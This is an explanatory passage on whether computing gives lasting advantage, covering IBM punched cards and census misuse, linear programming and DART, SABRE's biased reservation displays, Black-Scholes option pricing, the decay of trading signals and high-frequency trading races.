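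Most of IBM's growth in computers came after the decree, so the decree did not stop it from dominating that market. It may have limited IBM's dominance by giving competitors access to patents, parts and used machines, but nobody can measure how much. Personal computers did more to weaken IBM's position, because many other firms could make them. By 1995 the Justice Department was willing to drop the restrictions on IBM's personal computers, though it still suspected that the company had market power in mainframes, the large computers used by big organisations.

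IBM led its industry for more than half a century, far longer than Britain read the U-boat ciphers or the US Navy could easily track Soviet submarines. But it could never shut out every competitor. Remington Rand survived as a rival, the Census Bureau had built its own machines, and the courts could order IBM to change its contracts and license its inventions.

### Census data as an instrument of control

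Punched cards gave governments little advantage over one another, but they could give a government more power over the people it counted. The United States took control of the Philippines after the Spanish-American War and then fought a war against Filipino forces seeking independence. Officials would create a census bureau there only if the fighting ended, and the Library of Congress describes the 1903 census as a way of declaring victory.

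Census takers in the Philippines sent seven million cards to Washington, where Hollerith adapted his machines to speed up the work. The cards had spaces for "name of tribe" and the material of a person's house. Officials sorted Filipinos into about 25 language groups and five skin colours, and then into two classes, "civilized" and "wild", by which they meant Christian and non-Christian. The Washington office later tabulated the Cuban census of 1907, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Report of the Director to the Secretary of Commerce and Labor* (1908).

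The Library of Congress attributes part of this crudeness to the machine, because a hole can record only yes or no. But the officials chose the two classes. Hollerith's cards could already distinguish hundreds of occupations by combining holes, so they could have described Filipino society in much finer detail. The claim that punched cards helped establish American rule also needs some caution, because the army had defeated its main opponents before the counting started. The census helped the new government administer people it had already conquered.

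Old data could also serve purposes that nobody intended when collecting it. In the 1920s Congress used figures from the 1890 census to set immigration quotas that favoured northern and western Europe. The quotas cut immigration by 80 per cent and lasted more than four decades.

During the Second World War, the US government used census data against its own citizens. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau gave the army detailed local counts of Japanese Americans from the 1940 census, which the army used to plan the removal of about 110,000 people from the West Coast to camps. In 2007 the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer published evidence that the bureau had also given the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area in 1943. A wartime law had suspended the usual guarantee of confidentiality. The local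 counts probably made the removal quicker and more thorough, but the decision was political, and the army had the soldiers to enforce it.

The most serious accusation against IBM is that its German subsidiary, Dehomag, supplied machines and cards that helped the Nazis identify and persecute Jews, and that its New York headquarters knowingly kept the business going. The journalist Edwin Black made this argument in *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001). It is undisputed that Dehomag processed census returns for the regime from 1933. The 1939 German census also asked, on a separate form, whether each of a person's grandparents was Jewish.

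Black acknowledged that the Holocaust would have happened without IBM, but argued that the machines made it faster and larger. He compared the Netherlands, which had efficient registration and punched-card equipment, with France, where both were in disarray. The Nazis and their collaborators killed about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands and about a quarter of those in France.

Historians who criticised the book objected that Black often showed that the machines were present without showing what they did. Officials commonly found their victims through paper registers, police files and the membership lists of Jewish communities, and the killing squads in the occupied Soviet Union did not need tabulators. The comparison between the two countries does not isolate the machines' effect either, because the Netherlands also had unusually complete population registers on paper, a harsher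 German administration and fewer places to hide or escape to. There is strong evidence that registration put people in mortal danger, but the additional effect of punched cards is much harder to establish.

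## Computers in logistics: military planning and airline reservations

An organisation could use punched cards to count its trucks or customers, but not to work out which truck to send where. From the late 1930s mathematicians developed ways to make such decisions at the lowest cost, and the US military later used computers to plan the movement of troops and supplies. Airlines had a related problem, matching passengers to seats. American Airlines gained an early lead with a computer network called SABRE. Its commercial effects are unusually well documented because rival airlines complained about them and the government investigated.

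### How linear programming works

Linear programming is a method for allocating limited resources at the least cost when costs rise in proportion to quantities. Suppose depot A has 60 tons of supplies and depot B has 40, and two bases need 50 tons each. The table gives the cost of moving one ton.

| | To base 1 | To base 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| From depot A | $3 | $8 |
| From depot B | $2 | $4 |

An officer who filled the cheapest route first would send all 40 tons from depot B to base 1. Depot A would then have to send 10 tons to base 1 and 50 to base 2, and the total cost would be

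(40 × 2) + (10 × 3) + (50 × 8) = $510

To find the best plan, let *x* be the number of tons that go from A to base 1. Depot A sends its other 60 − *x* tons to base 2. Depot B sends 50 − *x* tons to base 1 and *x* − 10 to base 2. The cost is

3x + 8(60 − x) + 2(50 − x) + 4(x − 10) = 540 − 3x

No shipment can be negative, so *x* must be between 10 and 50. The cost falls by $3 for every ton added to *x*, so the lowest cost is $390, when *x* is 50. The best plan doesn't use the cheapest route, because depot B's supplies save more money at base 2.

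With one unknown, the possible plans lie along a line, and the cheapest is at one end. With many unknowns, they form a many-sided shape, and a cheapest plan lies at one of its corners. There are soon too many corners to check. For example, 70 people can be assigned to 70 jobs in about 10¹⁰⁰ ways. The simplex method starts at one corner and keeps moving to a neighbouring corner with a lower cost. It stops when no neighbour is cheaper. Because of the shape's geometry, no other corner is cheaper either.

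### Why the Soviet discovery brought little advantage

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich published the idea first. In 1938 the laboratory of a plywood trust asked him how to divide work among its machines. He realised that the same mathematics applied to transport, farming and cutting materials with little waste, and described the method in a 1939 booklet. His technique also calculated how much one more unit of each scarce resource would be worth. In the example above, an extra ton at depot B would save $4, because it would replace a ton that depot A was sending to base 2 for $8.

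These numbers looked like prices set by scarcity, whereas Soviet doctrine held that the value of goods came from labour. State planners rejected Kantorovich's proposals, and he could not publish his main book on the subject, written during the war, until 1959. Factory managers also had little reason to press for the method, since a plant that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year. The country had no electronic computers until the 1950s. As a result, the Soviet lead of about eight years in the mathematics did very little to raise production.

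George Dantzig, a mathematician working for the US Air Force, developed the simplex method in 1947 without knowing of Kantorovich's work. In the method's first large test that autumn, clerks with desk calculators used it to find the cheapest adequate diet from 77 foods. The work took about 120 person-days and produced a diet costing $39.69 a year, only 24 cents less than one the economist George Stigler had already found by informed trial and error. The Air Force's real planning problems were too large for the computers of the early 1950s, so its planners at first used a simpler model that calculated what a given plan would require but did not search for the best one.

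Dantzig and his colleagues presented their work at a conference in Chicago in 1949, and the papers came out as a book in 1951. Oil companies soon used linear programming to blend petrol. Publication gave away whatever lead the Air Force had, but it also brought in outside mathematicians and companies, who improved the method and wrote software for it. Kantorovich's booklet appeared in English in 1960.

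Military planners still use mathematics of this kind. Breaking Defense (2024) described ARTIV, an American program that calculates the best combination of aircraft, crews, routes and bases for an airlift. It relies mainly on mathematical optimisation rather than machine learning. Another part of the program then uses game theory and intelligence data to predict how an enemy might respond.

### Did DART repay decades of AI research?

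DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, helped the US military plan the movement of forces to the Persian Gulf in 1990 and 1991. A deployment plan lists thousands of units and shipments, each with an origin, a destination and a deadline. If a ship was late or a commander wanted tanks sooner, planners had to rework every part of the plan that the change affected. DART let them edit the plan on a screen and test whether the available ships and aircraft could carry it out.

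In its 1994 *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, the US Commerce Department wrote that DART had scheduled the transport of all American personnel and material from Europe to Saudi Arabia, and that this had "reportedly more than offset" everything the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) had spent on AI in 30 years. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, cited the same assessment but left out "reportedly" and extended the claim to all US government spending on AI. Tate was introducing a volume of papers from the research programme that had produced DART.

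The size of ARPA's spending makes the claim hard to believe. Its Strategic Computing programme, which began in the 1980s, was a ten-year, billion-dollar effort, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*. Some of that money went on chips and computer designs, and some of it came after the Gulf War. But the Defense Department as a whole was spending about $125 million a year on AI research by 1989, so 30 years of ARPA's work probably cost at least several hundred million dollars and may have cost $1 billion. The main American move from Europe to Saudi Arabia took about three months. To repay $1 billion in that time, DART would have had to save

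$1,000 million ÷ 90 days ≈ $11 million a day

That would be an extraordinary saving for software that scheduled ships and aircraft the military had to pay for anyway. It is more plausible that DART repaid the cost of the joint ARPA and Air Force programme behind it, which was about $66 million between 1989 and 1998. This would have required DART to save about $0.7 million a day.

Even a large saving would not show that DART gave the United States much advantage over Iraq. Better planning cannot make ships sail faster or add berths to a port. Another program in the Commerce Department's assessment cut the time to plan aircraft loads from about a week to an hour, but the flights took as long as before. Iraq also gave the coalition more than five months to assemble its forces before the bombing began. If poorer planning had delayed the troops from Europe by a few weeks, the coalition could probably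 have started its attack later and still won.

### What SABRE automated

American Airlines once tracked its flights on a wall-sized board in its Chicago office, where one man read changes through field glasses, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Ticket to Ride*. In 1952 the airline introduced the Reservisor, a device that lit a lamp on an agent's desk if a flight had space. The Reservisor reduced telephone calls but did not eliminate the paperwork of recording each passenger. *Distribution at American Airlines (A)* (Edelman, 2009) reported that a typical round-trip booking still took 12 people and up to three hours.

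SABRE combined the count of available seats with passengers' booking records. American Airlines and IBM built it using technology from SAGE, an American air-defence network that sent radar data over telephone lines to central computers. A reservations agent put a card for the route into a console and pressed buttons for the date and number of travellers. The request went by telephone line to a computer centre near New York, which replied within seconds and could store the passenger's name, itinerary and telephone number.

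The system was fully operational in 1964, after almost $40 million and 400 person-years of work. According to a company history by Sabre, the business that now runs it, two IBM computers served 1,500 terminals and processed 84,000 transactions a day. IBM's *Sabre* gives a capacity of 7,500 reservations an hour by the mid-1960s. At that rate, 84,000 transactions would take about 11 hours. IBM also reports that the average time to process a reservation fell from 90 minutes to several seconds. American itself reported a less dramatic benefit, which was that it needed 30 per cent fewer reservations staff.

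*A 1958 Univac airline reservation system* (Greenspun, 2021) cites a 1958 paper about a Univac reservations system that was already running and had been available 99.7 per cent of the time in its first six weeks. That system came before American's, although Sabre's history puts American a year ahead of any other airline in automating reservations. SABRE has a better claim to have introduced the first full computer record for each passenger.

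Any lead American gained from SABRE was short, because IBM, which already dominated the computer market, wanted to sell what it had learned. American had helped pay for SABRE's development, but IBM used the experience to build similar systems for Delta and Pan American in the 1960s and offered a packaged version, PARS, to any airline.

### Terminals in travel agencies

Travel agents still had to telephone the airlines to book seats. In the mid-1970s the industry discussed building a shared system for them, but the project collapsed when United and American withdrew to develop their own. *Estimating the Effects of Display Bias in Computer Reservation Systems* (1990) notes that these were the two largest domestic airlines and already had the best internal systems. Both began installing terminals in travel agencies in 1976, and American had equipped about 130 by the end of the year.

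American Airlines reported that its first 200 agency installations brought in $20.1 million of extra passenger revenue a year, or about $100,000 per agency. This self-reported figure measured revenue rather than profit, but it helps explain why TWA, Eastern and Delta soon offered systems too.

Deregulation made the terminals far more valuable. From 1978 American airlines could choose their own routes and fares, and travellers needed help to compare them. The number of travel agency locations rose from about 12,000 in 1976 to 27,000 in the mid-1980s, according to *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. Most agencies used only one reservation system because each system had its own commands and accounting records. To be useful, that system had to list the flights of every major airline, including its owner's competitors.

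### How biased screens worked

The owner of a reservation system could decide which flights a travel agent saw first. A federal appeals court gave an example in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (7th Cir. 1985). A customer in Denver wants to fly to New York at about noon. Frontier has a non-stop flight at noon and United has one at 12:25. A neutral program would list Frontier first because its flight leaves at the requested time. United's system could add a 30-minute penalty to every competitor's flight. Frontier's flight would then count as 30 minutes from the requested time and United's as 25, so United's would appear first.

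The screen still showed the correct departure times, and an attentive agent could choose the Frontier flight. But each screen held only eight flights, so a few such adjustments could push a convenient flight onto the next screen. Duliba, Kauffman and Lucas (1996), in *Appropriability and the Indirect Value of CRS Ownership in the Airline Industry*, cited an estimate that agents made more than 90 per cent of bookings from the first screen.

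By then the advantage came mainly from controlling the information that other airlines' potential customers received, whereas earlier it had come mainly from processing reservations faster than other airlines. Frontier could have had an equally good computer and still lost passengers at travel agencies that used United's.

### Estimates of the extra revenue

The first detailed estimate, a 1983 analysis from United, concluded that the airline's revenue rose by 13 per cent when an agency used its system, Apollo, instead of another airline's. United later argued that only about half of this was extra sales, and that the rest was business it had avoided losing to the owner of a competing system. Both parts matter when judging an advantage over rivals. GAO thought the evidence was too weak to support a firm estimate for the industry and asked the Department of Transportation to investigate.

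*Competition in the Airline Computerized Reservation System Industry* (Rezendes, 1988), presented to Congress on behalf of GAO, reports that the system owners' own analyses put the extra revenue at 9 to 24 per cent before the government banned biased displays in 1984, and 9 to 15 per cent afterwards. The department's separate analysis put it at 12 to 40 per cent after the ban. These figures rest on estimates of what the airlines would have earned without their systems, and the wide ranges show how uncertain they were. Even 9 per cent was a large gain in an industry with thin profit margins, because carrying one more passenger in an empty seat costs an airline very little.

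The owners also charged other airlines a fee for every flight segment an agent booked. In 1986 the usual fee was about $1.85, roughly double what it cost SABRE or Apollo to provide a booking. Other airlines could hardly refuse to pay. Continental withheld fees from TWA's system for six weeks in 1984 but lost so much revenue that it gave in. GAO estimated that in 1986, excess fees and extra ticket sales together transferred $342.9 million to American and $302.6 million to United's system.

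Estimates of how profitable SABRE was depended heavily on who made them. The figures below are internal rates of return, which express an investment's earnings as a yearly interest rate.

| Source of estimate | Annual return on SABRE |
|---|---:|
| American Airlines, 1985 | 18.8% |
| Consultants for 11 competing airlines, 1985 | 65.7% |
| The consultants' estimate recalculated from cash flow | 45.7% |
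| Department of Transportation data, 1988 | 69–130% |

American's figure was so low mainly because it left out the extra ticket sales. GAO rejected that choice but also found mistakes in the consultants' work, including double counting. The later government estimate makes American's claim to have earned an ordinary return very hard to accept, but it does not prove that the consultants had been right, because it covers a different period.

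### A large share of bookings but not of flights

SABRE was the largest of the five airline-owned systems. Rezendes gave these national shares of the systems' revenue.

| System | Main owners | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| SABRE | American | 43% |
| Apollo | United | 32% |
| PARS | TWA and Northwest | 10% |
| System One | Texas Air | 10% |
| DATAS II | Delta | 5% |

The airlines that owned reservation systems were strongest around their main airports. American's SABRE had 91 per cent of the business in Dallas, and United's Apollo had 76 per cent in Denver. This partly reflected the airlines' existing strength, since a travel agent in Dallas sold many American flights and had good reason to choose American's system. GAO also believed that United and American succeeded in this market because regulators had given them broad national route networks before 1978. Airlines with fewer routes could not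 have justified the investment alone.

Although American's reservation system handled more than two-fifths of the country's computerised bookings, the airline carried only about a seventh of its air traffic. Biased screens could win passengers choosing between similar flights, but American still needed aircraft, crews and airport gates to compete on routes it did not serve.

Long contracts made it hard for the systems to win agencies from one another. An agency usually signed for five years and had to pay heavy damages if it left early. Only 1,107 of the 24,693 subscribing agencies, about 4.5 per cent, changed systems in 1986. Software that connected one personal computer to several systems was already feasible, but the Department of Transportation reported that resistance from the systems' owners had kept it off the market. Even so, SABRE's share fell from 49 per cent in 1983 to 43 per cent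 in 1986 as Apollo, System One and DATAS II gained ground.

### The 1984 rules and their limits

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which had long regulated airline fares and routes, issued rules against biased displays on 27 July 1984. Edelman mistakenly credits the rules to the Department of Transportation, which took over enforcement when the board closed at the end of that year. The rules took effect in November and barred airlines from ranking flights by carrier, with an exception for certain foreign airlines. Airlines that owned reservation systems also had to charge every airline the same booking fee and share the marketing data their systems collected.

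United challenged the rules and lost. The owners of both large systems set their new uniform fees high enough to increase the total they collected, and some airlines had to pay several times as much as before. Republic Airlines challenged the ban on price discrimination in court because its charges had gone up.

The ban did not remove all of the owners' extra revenue either. The Department of Transportation attributed what remained to a "halo effect", meaning that agents favoured an airline with which they had a close business relationship. GAO later reported that a system's close links to its owner's internal records could also make booking that airline easier and more reliable than booking others. United and American replied that the remaining differences had little effect and that their systems were eliminating them.

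Disputes about how reservation systems displayed flights continued through the next decade. In 1997 the Federal Register recorded complaints that Apollo had changed its listing of single-plane flights to favour United and US Airways over Alaska Airlines and Midwest Express. Regulators could ban an obvious penalty on a competitor's flights. But any ranking requires a choice about how to weigh price, departure time and stops, so a system's owner could look for a seemingly neutral formula that suited its own schedule.

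### From better bookings to better prices

Reservations data also helped airlines decide how many seats to sell cheaply. By 1986 airlines were using SABRE software for this purpose, known as revenue management. In its simplest form, if *p* is the chance that a full-fare passenger will later want a seat, the airline should keep the seat back when

p × full fare > discount fare

If a full fare is $300 and a discount fare is $100, an airline should refuse the discount passenger when the probability of later selling the seat at full fare is above one-third. Data on past bookings improve the estimate of that probability, and SABRE gave American Airlines a large amount of such data.

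This was a form of compounding, because a system built to sell seats produced data that made the seats more profitable. But by the end of the 1980s, SABRE's managers were selling the method to other airlines through software and consulting services. The value of better estimates is also limited, since even perfect knowledge of demand cannot fill an aircraft when too few people want to fly.

### American becomes a customer

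American's parent company sold some of SABRE's shares to the public in 1996 and completed its separation from SABRE in March 2000. United and the other U.S. airlines that owned reservation systems also gave them up. The last sale was in 2003, when three airlines sold Worldspan to two private investment firms.

The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) ended most of the rules on 31 January 2004 and the ban on biased displays on 31 July. American airlines no longer controlled any of the reservation systems, so the original reason for the rules no longer applied. Airlines were also selling more tickets through their own websites. They could withhold their cheapest internet fares from a system until it offered lower fees, and two of the four remaining systems had already offered them.

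The systems kept considerable power over airlines even when airlines no longer owned them. The average booking fee rose from about $1.85 a segment in 1986 to $4.25 in 2002, while general inflation would have raised it only to about $3. In 2001 American paid more than $424 million for 112.4 million segments booked through all the systems, including the one it had created.

In 2006 American Airlines announced that it would charge travel agents $3.50 for every flight segment they booked through SABRE and other reservation systems that would not cut their fees. Agents were indignant, partly because American had spent years persuading them to install SABRE. By August American had largely agreed on prices with SABRE. SABRE's power over bookings had lasted for three decades, but SABRE was now a separate company and could use that power against American.

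### Whether information technology gives firms a lasting edge

Duliba and colleagues tested whether the owners had gained more than booking fees. They compared market shares on 72 routes over five years, using a model in which each airline has a score, *a*, that depends on factors such as how many local agencies use its system. The share of airline *i* is

e^(aᵢ) ÷ the sum of e^a for all airlines on the route

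If two airlines have equal scores, each gets half the passengers. If terminals in travel agencies raised one airline's score by a hypothetical 0.2, its share would rise to 55 per cent. The researchers also followed ten airlines for twelve years. In both analyses, airlines with more terminals in travel agencies performed better.

The association does not prove that the terminals caused the success, because strong airlines could afford to install more of them. Duliba and colleagues cite two earlier studies that disagree. Severin Borenstein's 1991 study found no significant effect from reservation systems after allowing for an airline's dominance at an airport, while Banker and Johnston's 1995 study found a significant effect. The government's evidence of extra revenue makes some effect likely, but the systems were not enough to protect a weak airline. Eastern owned a system and closed in 1991,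 and TWA went bankrupt the next year. Southwest, which would not let agents book its flights directly through the systems, remained profitable by offering low fares on routes with few competitors.

Research on other industries shows how hard it is to keep the gains from a new computer system. Banker and Kauffman found in 1988 that cash machines helped bank branches keep deposits more than attract new ones. Dos Santos and Peffers reported in 1995 that banks that adopted cash machines early gained profit and market share, while later adopters gained only profit. Adopting early helped, but the later banks could buy the same machines.

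In the 1990s, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that companies earned very high returns on their spending on information technology. In related work they found that this spending raised productivity but had no clear effect on returns to shareholders. Both results can be true if competition forces companies to pass most of their savings on to customers. A computer system can then be worth buying even if it gives its owner no advantage over competitors who also bought one.

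In his 2003 article *IT Doesn't Matter*, the business writer Nicholas Carr argued that information technology was becoming like electricity, which every company needs but none can use to gain an advantage over its competitors. His argument fits the basic reservation systems, which IBM sold to any airline that could pay. It fits the agency terminals less well, because their value came from contracts and from thousands of agents who had learned one set of commands. A competitor could buy a similar computer in a year but needed much longer to win over those agents.

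Andrew McAfee and Brynjolfsson disputed Carr's view in 2008. They found that since the mid-1990s, the gap between leading and lagging companies had grown most in American industries that spent heavily on information technology. Companies in those industries also changed rank more often. A good system could therefore put a company further ahead than before, but competitors were also more likely to overtake it.

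## Speed and prediction in financial trading

Trading profits are easier to study than an airline's gains from a reservation system, because exchanges record the price and time of every trade. Researchers can use these records to measure how fast an information-processing advantage loses its value. In trading, the advantage is usually that a trader notices a wrong price before others do. Turning this into profit takes little more than capital and access to the market. But buying an underpriced asset helps push its price up, so using the advantage tends to destroy the opportunity.

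### Options before and after the Black–Scholes formula

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike price, until an expiry date. If the strike price is $100 and the share is at $110 on that date, the option is worth $10. If the share is below $100, the option is worthless. Warrants are similar, but companies issue them on their own shares. In the early 1960s nobody had a reliable way to calculate what either was worth before it expired.

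Sheen Kassouf, an investor and economics doctoral student, noticed that a warrant and its share tend to rise and fall together. A trader could therefore sell an overpriced warrant and buy some of the shares to offset the risk. *An Equation and Its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) reports that Kassouf more than doubled $100,000 in four years this way, a return of at least 19 per cent a year. In 1967 Kassouf and the mathematician Edward Thorp explained the method in their book *Beat the Market*.

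That year Thorp also began using a better formula to find grossly overpriced options to sell. It was almost the same as the one that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973, so Thorp had a lead of about six years. Thorp had reached a crucial step by "guesswork not proof", whereas Black and Scholes could prove theirs. Their formula for the value of a call option is

C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rt) × N(d₂)

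where

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)t] ÷ (σ√t)  and  d₂ = d₁ − σ√t

*S* is the share price, *K* the strike price, *t* the time left in years and *r* the interest rate on a safe loan. The volatility, *σ*, measures how much the share price fluctuates in a year. *N(d)* is the probability that a variable with a standard bell-shaped distribution falls below *d*.

Suppose a share costs $100 and has a volatility of 30 per cent, the interest rate is 5 per cent, and an option to buy at $100 has three months left. The Black-Scholes formula values the option at $6.58. If the option is selling for $8, a trader can sell it and buy 0.56 of a share (the value of *N(d₁)*). If the share price then rises slightly, the gain on the shares roughly offsets the loss on the option. The trader adjusts the holding as the price moves and, if the volatility estimate is right, makes about $1.42 before trading costs.

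Once the Black-Scholes formula was public, anyone could learn to price options with it. Volatility was the only input that had to be estimated, and Fischer Black sold sheets of calculated prices to traders who did not want to do the mathematics. Dealers on the Chicago options exchange, which opened in 1973, used the sheets to find two options on the same share whose prices were inconsistent. They sold the relatively overpriced option and bought the relatively underpriced one.

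### How the mispricing shrank

Option prices in Chicago at first differed considerably from those given by the Black-Scholes formula. Dan Galai, a student of Scholes, used the formula to pick out mispriced options from the exchange's first seven months and found clear profits on paper, but a trading cost of 1 per cent removed almost all of them. Chiras and Manaster reported a much larger profit, nearly 10 per cent a month between 1973 and 1975. Part of it was probably an illusion, because they used end-of-day prices and the last trades in two options may have taken place hours apart.

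Blomeyer and Klemkosky avoided that problem by using individual trades from twelve days in 1977 and 1978. The formula still identified mispriced options, but trading costs and interest turned the average profit into a loss.

The dealers on the exchange had the best chance of making money because they paid the least to trade. Klemkosky and Resnick looked for mismatches between the prices of options and their underlying shares in the same period and found 540 possible trades. At a cost of $20 a trade, typical for a member of the exchange, 27 per cent would have made a profit, compared with only 7 per cent at $60, the cost for an outsider.

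MacKenzie concludes that by the second half of the 1970s the gaps between Chicago prices and the formula's prices were too small to matter economically. Rubinstein's measurements in *Implied Binomial Trees* (1994) support this. If the formula is right, all options on the same share that expire on the same date should imply the same volatility. Rubinstein took pairs of options with different strike prices, found the single volatility that best fitted both, and recorded the remaining error.

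| Period | Type of option | Typical error |
|---|---|---:|
| 1976–78 | Individual shares | about 2% |
| 1986 | S&P 500 share index | 0.7% |
| 1987 | S&P 500 share index | 1.6% |
| 1988 | S&P 500 share index | 7.0% |
| 1990 | S&P 500 share index | 11.2% |
| 1992 | S&P 500 share index | 15.3% |

The figures of 2 and 0.7 per cent are not strictly comparable, because the options were of different kinds. The rise after 1987 is much more striking. Rubinstein suspected that the stock market crash of October 1987 had changed how traders valued options. The formula assumes that prices move smoothly, so it treats a sudden crash as almost impossible. People who had bought protection against a large fall made huge profits in the week of the crash, and traders charged much more for that protection afterwards.

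By 1986, almost everyone was pricing options with the same formula and probably underpricing the risk of a crash. Knowing the formula no longer gave a trader an advantage, but understanding its weakness still could. The large errors of the early 1990s were not necessarily opportunities for profit. Rubinstein assumed that traders could not make money from them but did not test this.

The formula may explain only part of the earlier improvement. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, argue that prices came to match the formula partly because traders used it to find bargains. Mixon (2009), in *Option markets and implied volatility*, attributes more of the improvement to the exchange itself. Mixon estimates that for a share with a volatility of 30 per cent, option prices implied a volatility of 54 per cent in the 1870s, compared with 36 per cent on a modern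 exchange. The price of a typical one-month option is roughly proportional to volatility, so buyers in the 1870s paid about 50 per cent more. Most of this excess disappeared as soon as the Chicago exchange opened.

Both explanations are probably right. A central exchange brought in competing sellers, who would lower option prices in general, while the formula helped traders compare one option with another. Galai's results also show that opening the exchange did not bring prices fully into line at once.

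### What happens to a signal after publication

Researchers have published dozens of signals that seem to predict which shares will do better than others. For example, shares that have risen over the past year tend to keep rising for some months. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 such signals to find out whether they kept working after publication.

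A trading signal may stop working because it was a fluke, since anyone who tests enough patterns on old data will find some that worked by chance. A real signal may also stop working once traders learn about it and compete the profit away. McLean and Pontiff separated these causes by dividing each signal's history into three periods, as Advisor Perspectives' *Can Investors Profit Using Academic Research* (2014) explains. They recreated the original result, then tested the signal between the end of the original data and publication, and again after publication. Few traders should have known about the signal in the middle period, so any fall in its returns then should mostly reflect luck in the original data.

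Average returns were 26 per cent lower than in the original studies during the period between the end of each study's data and its publication, and 58 per cent lower after publication. A signal that originally earned 1 per cent a month would therefore earn 0.74 per cent a month in the period before publication and 0.42 per cent afterwards.

| Period | Monthly return |
|---|---:|
| Covered by the original study | 1.00% |
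| After the study's data ended but before publication | 0.74% |
| After publication | 0.42% |

McLean and Pontiff attribute the difference of 32 percentage points to traders who learned from the publications. Publication removed about 43 per cent of the remaining return, which was 74 per cent of the original (0.32 ÷ 0.74). They treat the earlier 26 per cent decline as the most that statistical bias could explain, because some of it may have come from traders who learned about a signal from a conference or a draft before it appeared in a journal.

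The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. Fortune's *Academics academia destroys stock picking strategies* (2012) reported that an early draft, covering 82 signals, found a decline of only about 35 per cent after publication. That decline was largest for signals involving large companies whose shares are easy to trade. The final version similarly found that returns stayed higher where shares were risky to hold or hard to buy and sell. This supports the idea that traders caused the decline, because they would probably use up the cheap and easy opportunities first.

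Signals with the highest original returns also lost the most after publication, though this is weaker evidence that traders learned from the research. The best signals would attract the most traders, but a signal that looked exceptionally good partly through luck would also fall further.

After publication, the average signal kept 42 per cent of its original return. Some of this may be payment for taking risks that other investors avoid, and trading costs may use up much of the rest. The study covers only published signals, and a researcher who finds a very profitable signal has a reason to trade on it quietly instead, so these figures may be a poor guide to how long a secret signal lasts.

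### Racing between two markets

Some trading firms profit from public information by reacting to it first. Latency is the delay between an event and the response to it. Latency arbitrage means profiting from an out-of-date price before the trader who quoted it can change it.

Investors can invest in the 500 large American companies in the S&P 500 index through a futures contract, which trades in Chicago, or through a fund that holds the shares, which trades in and around New York. Somebody in New York might be offering the fund at $100.00 a share when the futures price jumps, which implies that the fund is now worth $100.05. The first firm to get an order to New York can buy 1,000 shares at the old price, sell the equivalent in futures and make $50, and the offer is gone by the time the second firm's order arrives.

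Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied this pair of markets from 2005 to 2011. The two prices moved together almost perfectly over a minute or an hour, but hardly at all over a millisecond (a thousandth of a second). According to Romero's summary in *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (2015), the median opportunity to profit from a gap between the prices shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, while the profit from each opportunity stayed about the same.

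If the decline was steady, the time available halved about every 19 months:

6 years × ln 2 ÷ ln(97/7) ≈ 1.6 years

A firm that took 50 milliseconds to react would have caught the typical opportunity in 2005 but been too slow for it by early 2007.

Firms spent heavily to keep up. In 2010 a new fibre-optic cable cut the transmission time between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds. It cost $300 million to build, and trading firms reportedly paid as much as $300,000 a month to use it. Within a few years, microwave towers and lasers made it look obsolete. Other firms rented space for their computers inside the exchanges' own buildings, where staff measured the cables to make sure no customer's was a few feet shorter than another's.

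Normally, competition should eliminate an easy profit, as it did for mispriced options. Here competition shortened the opportunity without reducing the profit, because of how exchanges handle orders. They process them one at a time in order of arrival. Suppose *n* equally fast firms all see the futures price change at the same moment. One of them has an old offer in the fund and tries to cancel it, while the other *n* − 1 try to buy. If each is equally likely to arrive first, the chance that the owner loses the trade is

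(n − 1)/n

When news makes a posted price out of date, the firm that posted it races to cancel it while other firms race to trade on it. If ten firms are equally fast and well informed, there is a 90 per cent chance that one of the other nine gets there first. Firms that post prices therefore charge all their customers slightly more to cover these losses, so ordinary investors end up paying for the race.

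### A lasting prize without a lasting winner

The losers of these races are hard to study because an ordinary record of trades shows only the orders that succeeded. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used a legal request to obtain every message the London Stock Exchange had exchanged with traders over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. They counted a race when several firms went for the same offer within a tiny fraction of a second and some of them failed.

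For a typical share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, there were 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Light travels 1.5 to 3 kilometres in that time. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the loser's, but the exchange processed it first because of random variation in its computers.

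The average race between trading firms was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races would have lost money a second later. But races accounted for about 22 per cent of trading in FTSE 100 shares, and they added a cost equal to 0.0053 per cent of all other trading, or 53 pence on a £10,000 purchase. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that firms compete for about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. They extrapolated that figure from a few weeks of trading on one exchange, and it does not subtract what firms spend on equipment and staff.

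Six firms accounted for 82 per cent of race wins and 87 per cent of losses, and the top three for 55 per cent of wins and 66 per cent of losses. The six were mostly racing one another, and even the best of them often lost. They did have an advantage over slower traders, who provided 58 per cent of the offers that racing firms took but won only about a fifth of the races.

The profits from being fastest have therefore lasted much longer than any single firm's lead. They were available in both 2005 and 2015, but the speed needed to capture them kept rising. The owner of a better cable or microwave link could expect to stay ahead for a few years at most. In the simple model of growth and erosion, a firm could reinvest most of its profits and only stop its lead from shrinking. Budish and colleagues' model goes further and predicts that firms will spend what they earn from speed on becoming faster.

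The same few firms may keep winning anyway, because newcomers have to match years of spending on equipment and hire skilled staff before they win anything. The London data cover only nine weeks, which is too short to see whether firms drop out of the top six. IBM held its position for decades, but its customers had millions of cards that fitted only its machines, and nothing comparable ties an exchange to the firm that was fastest last year.

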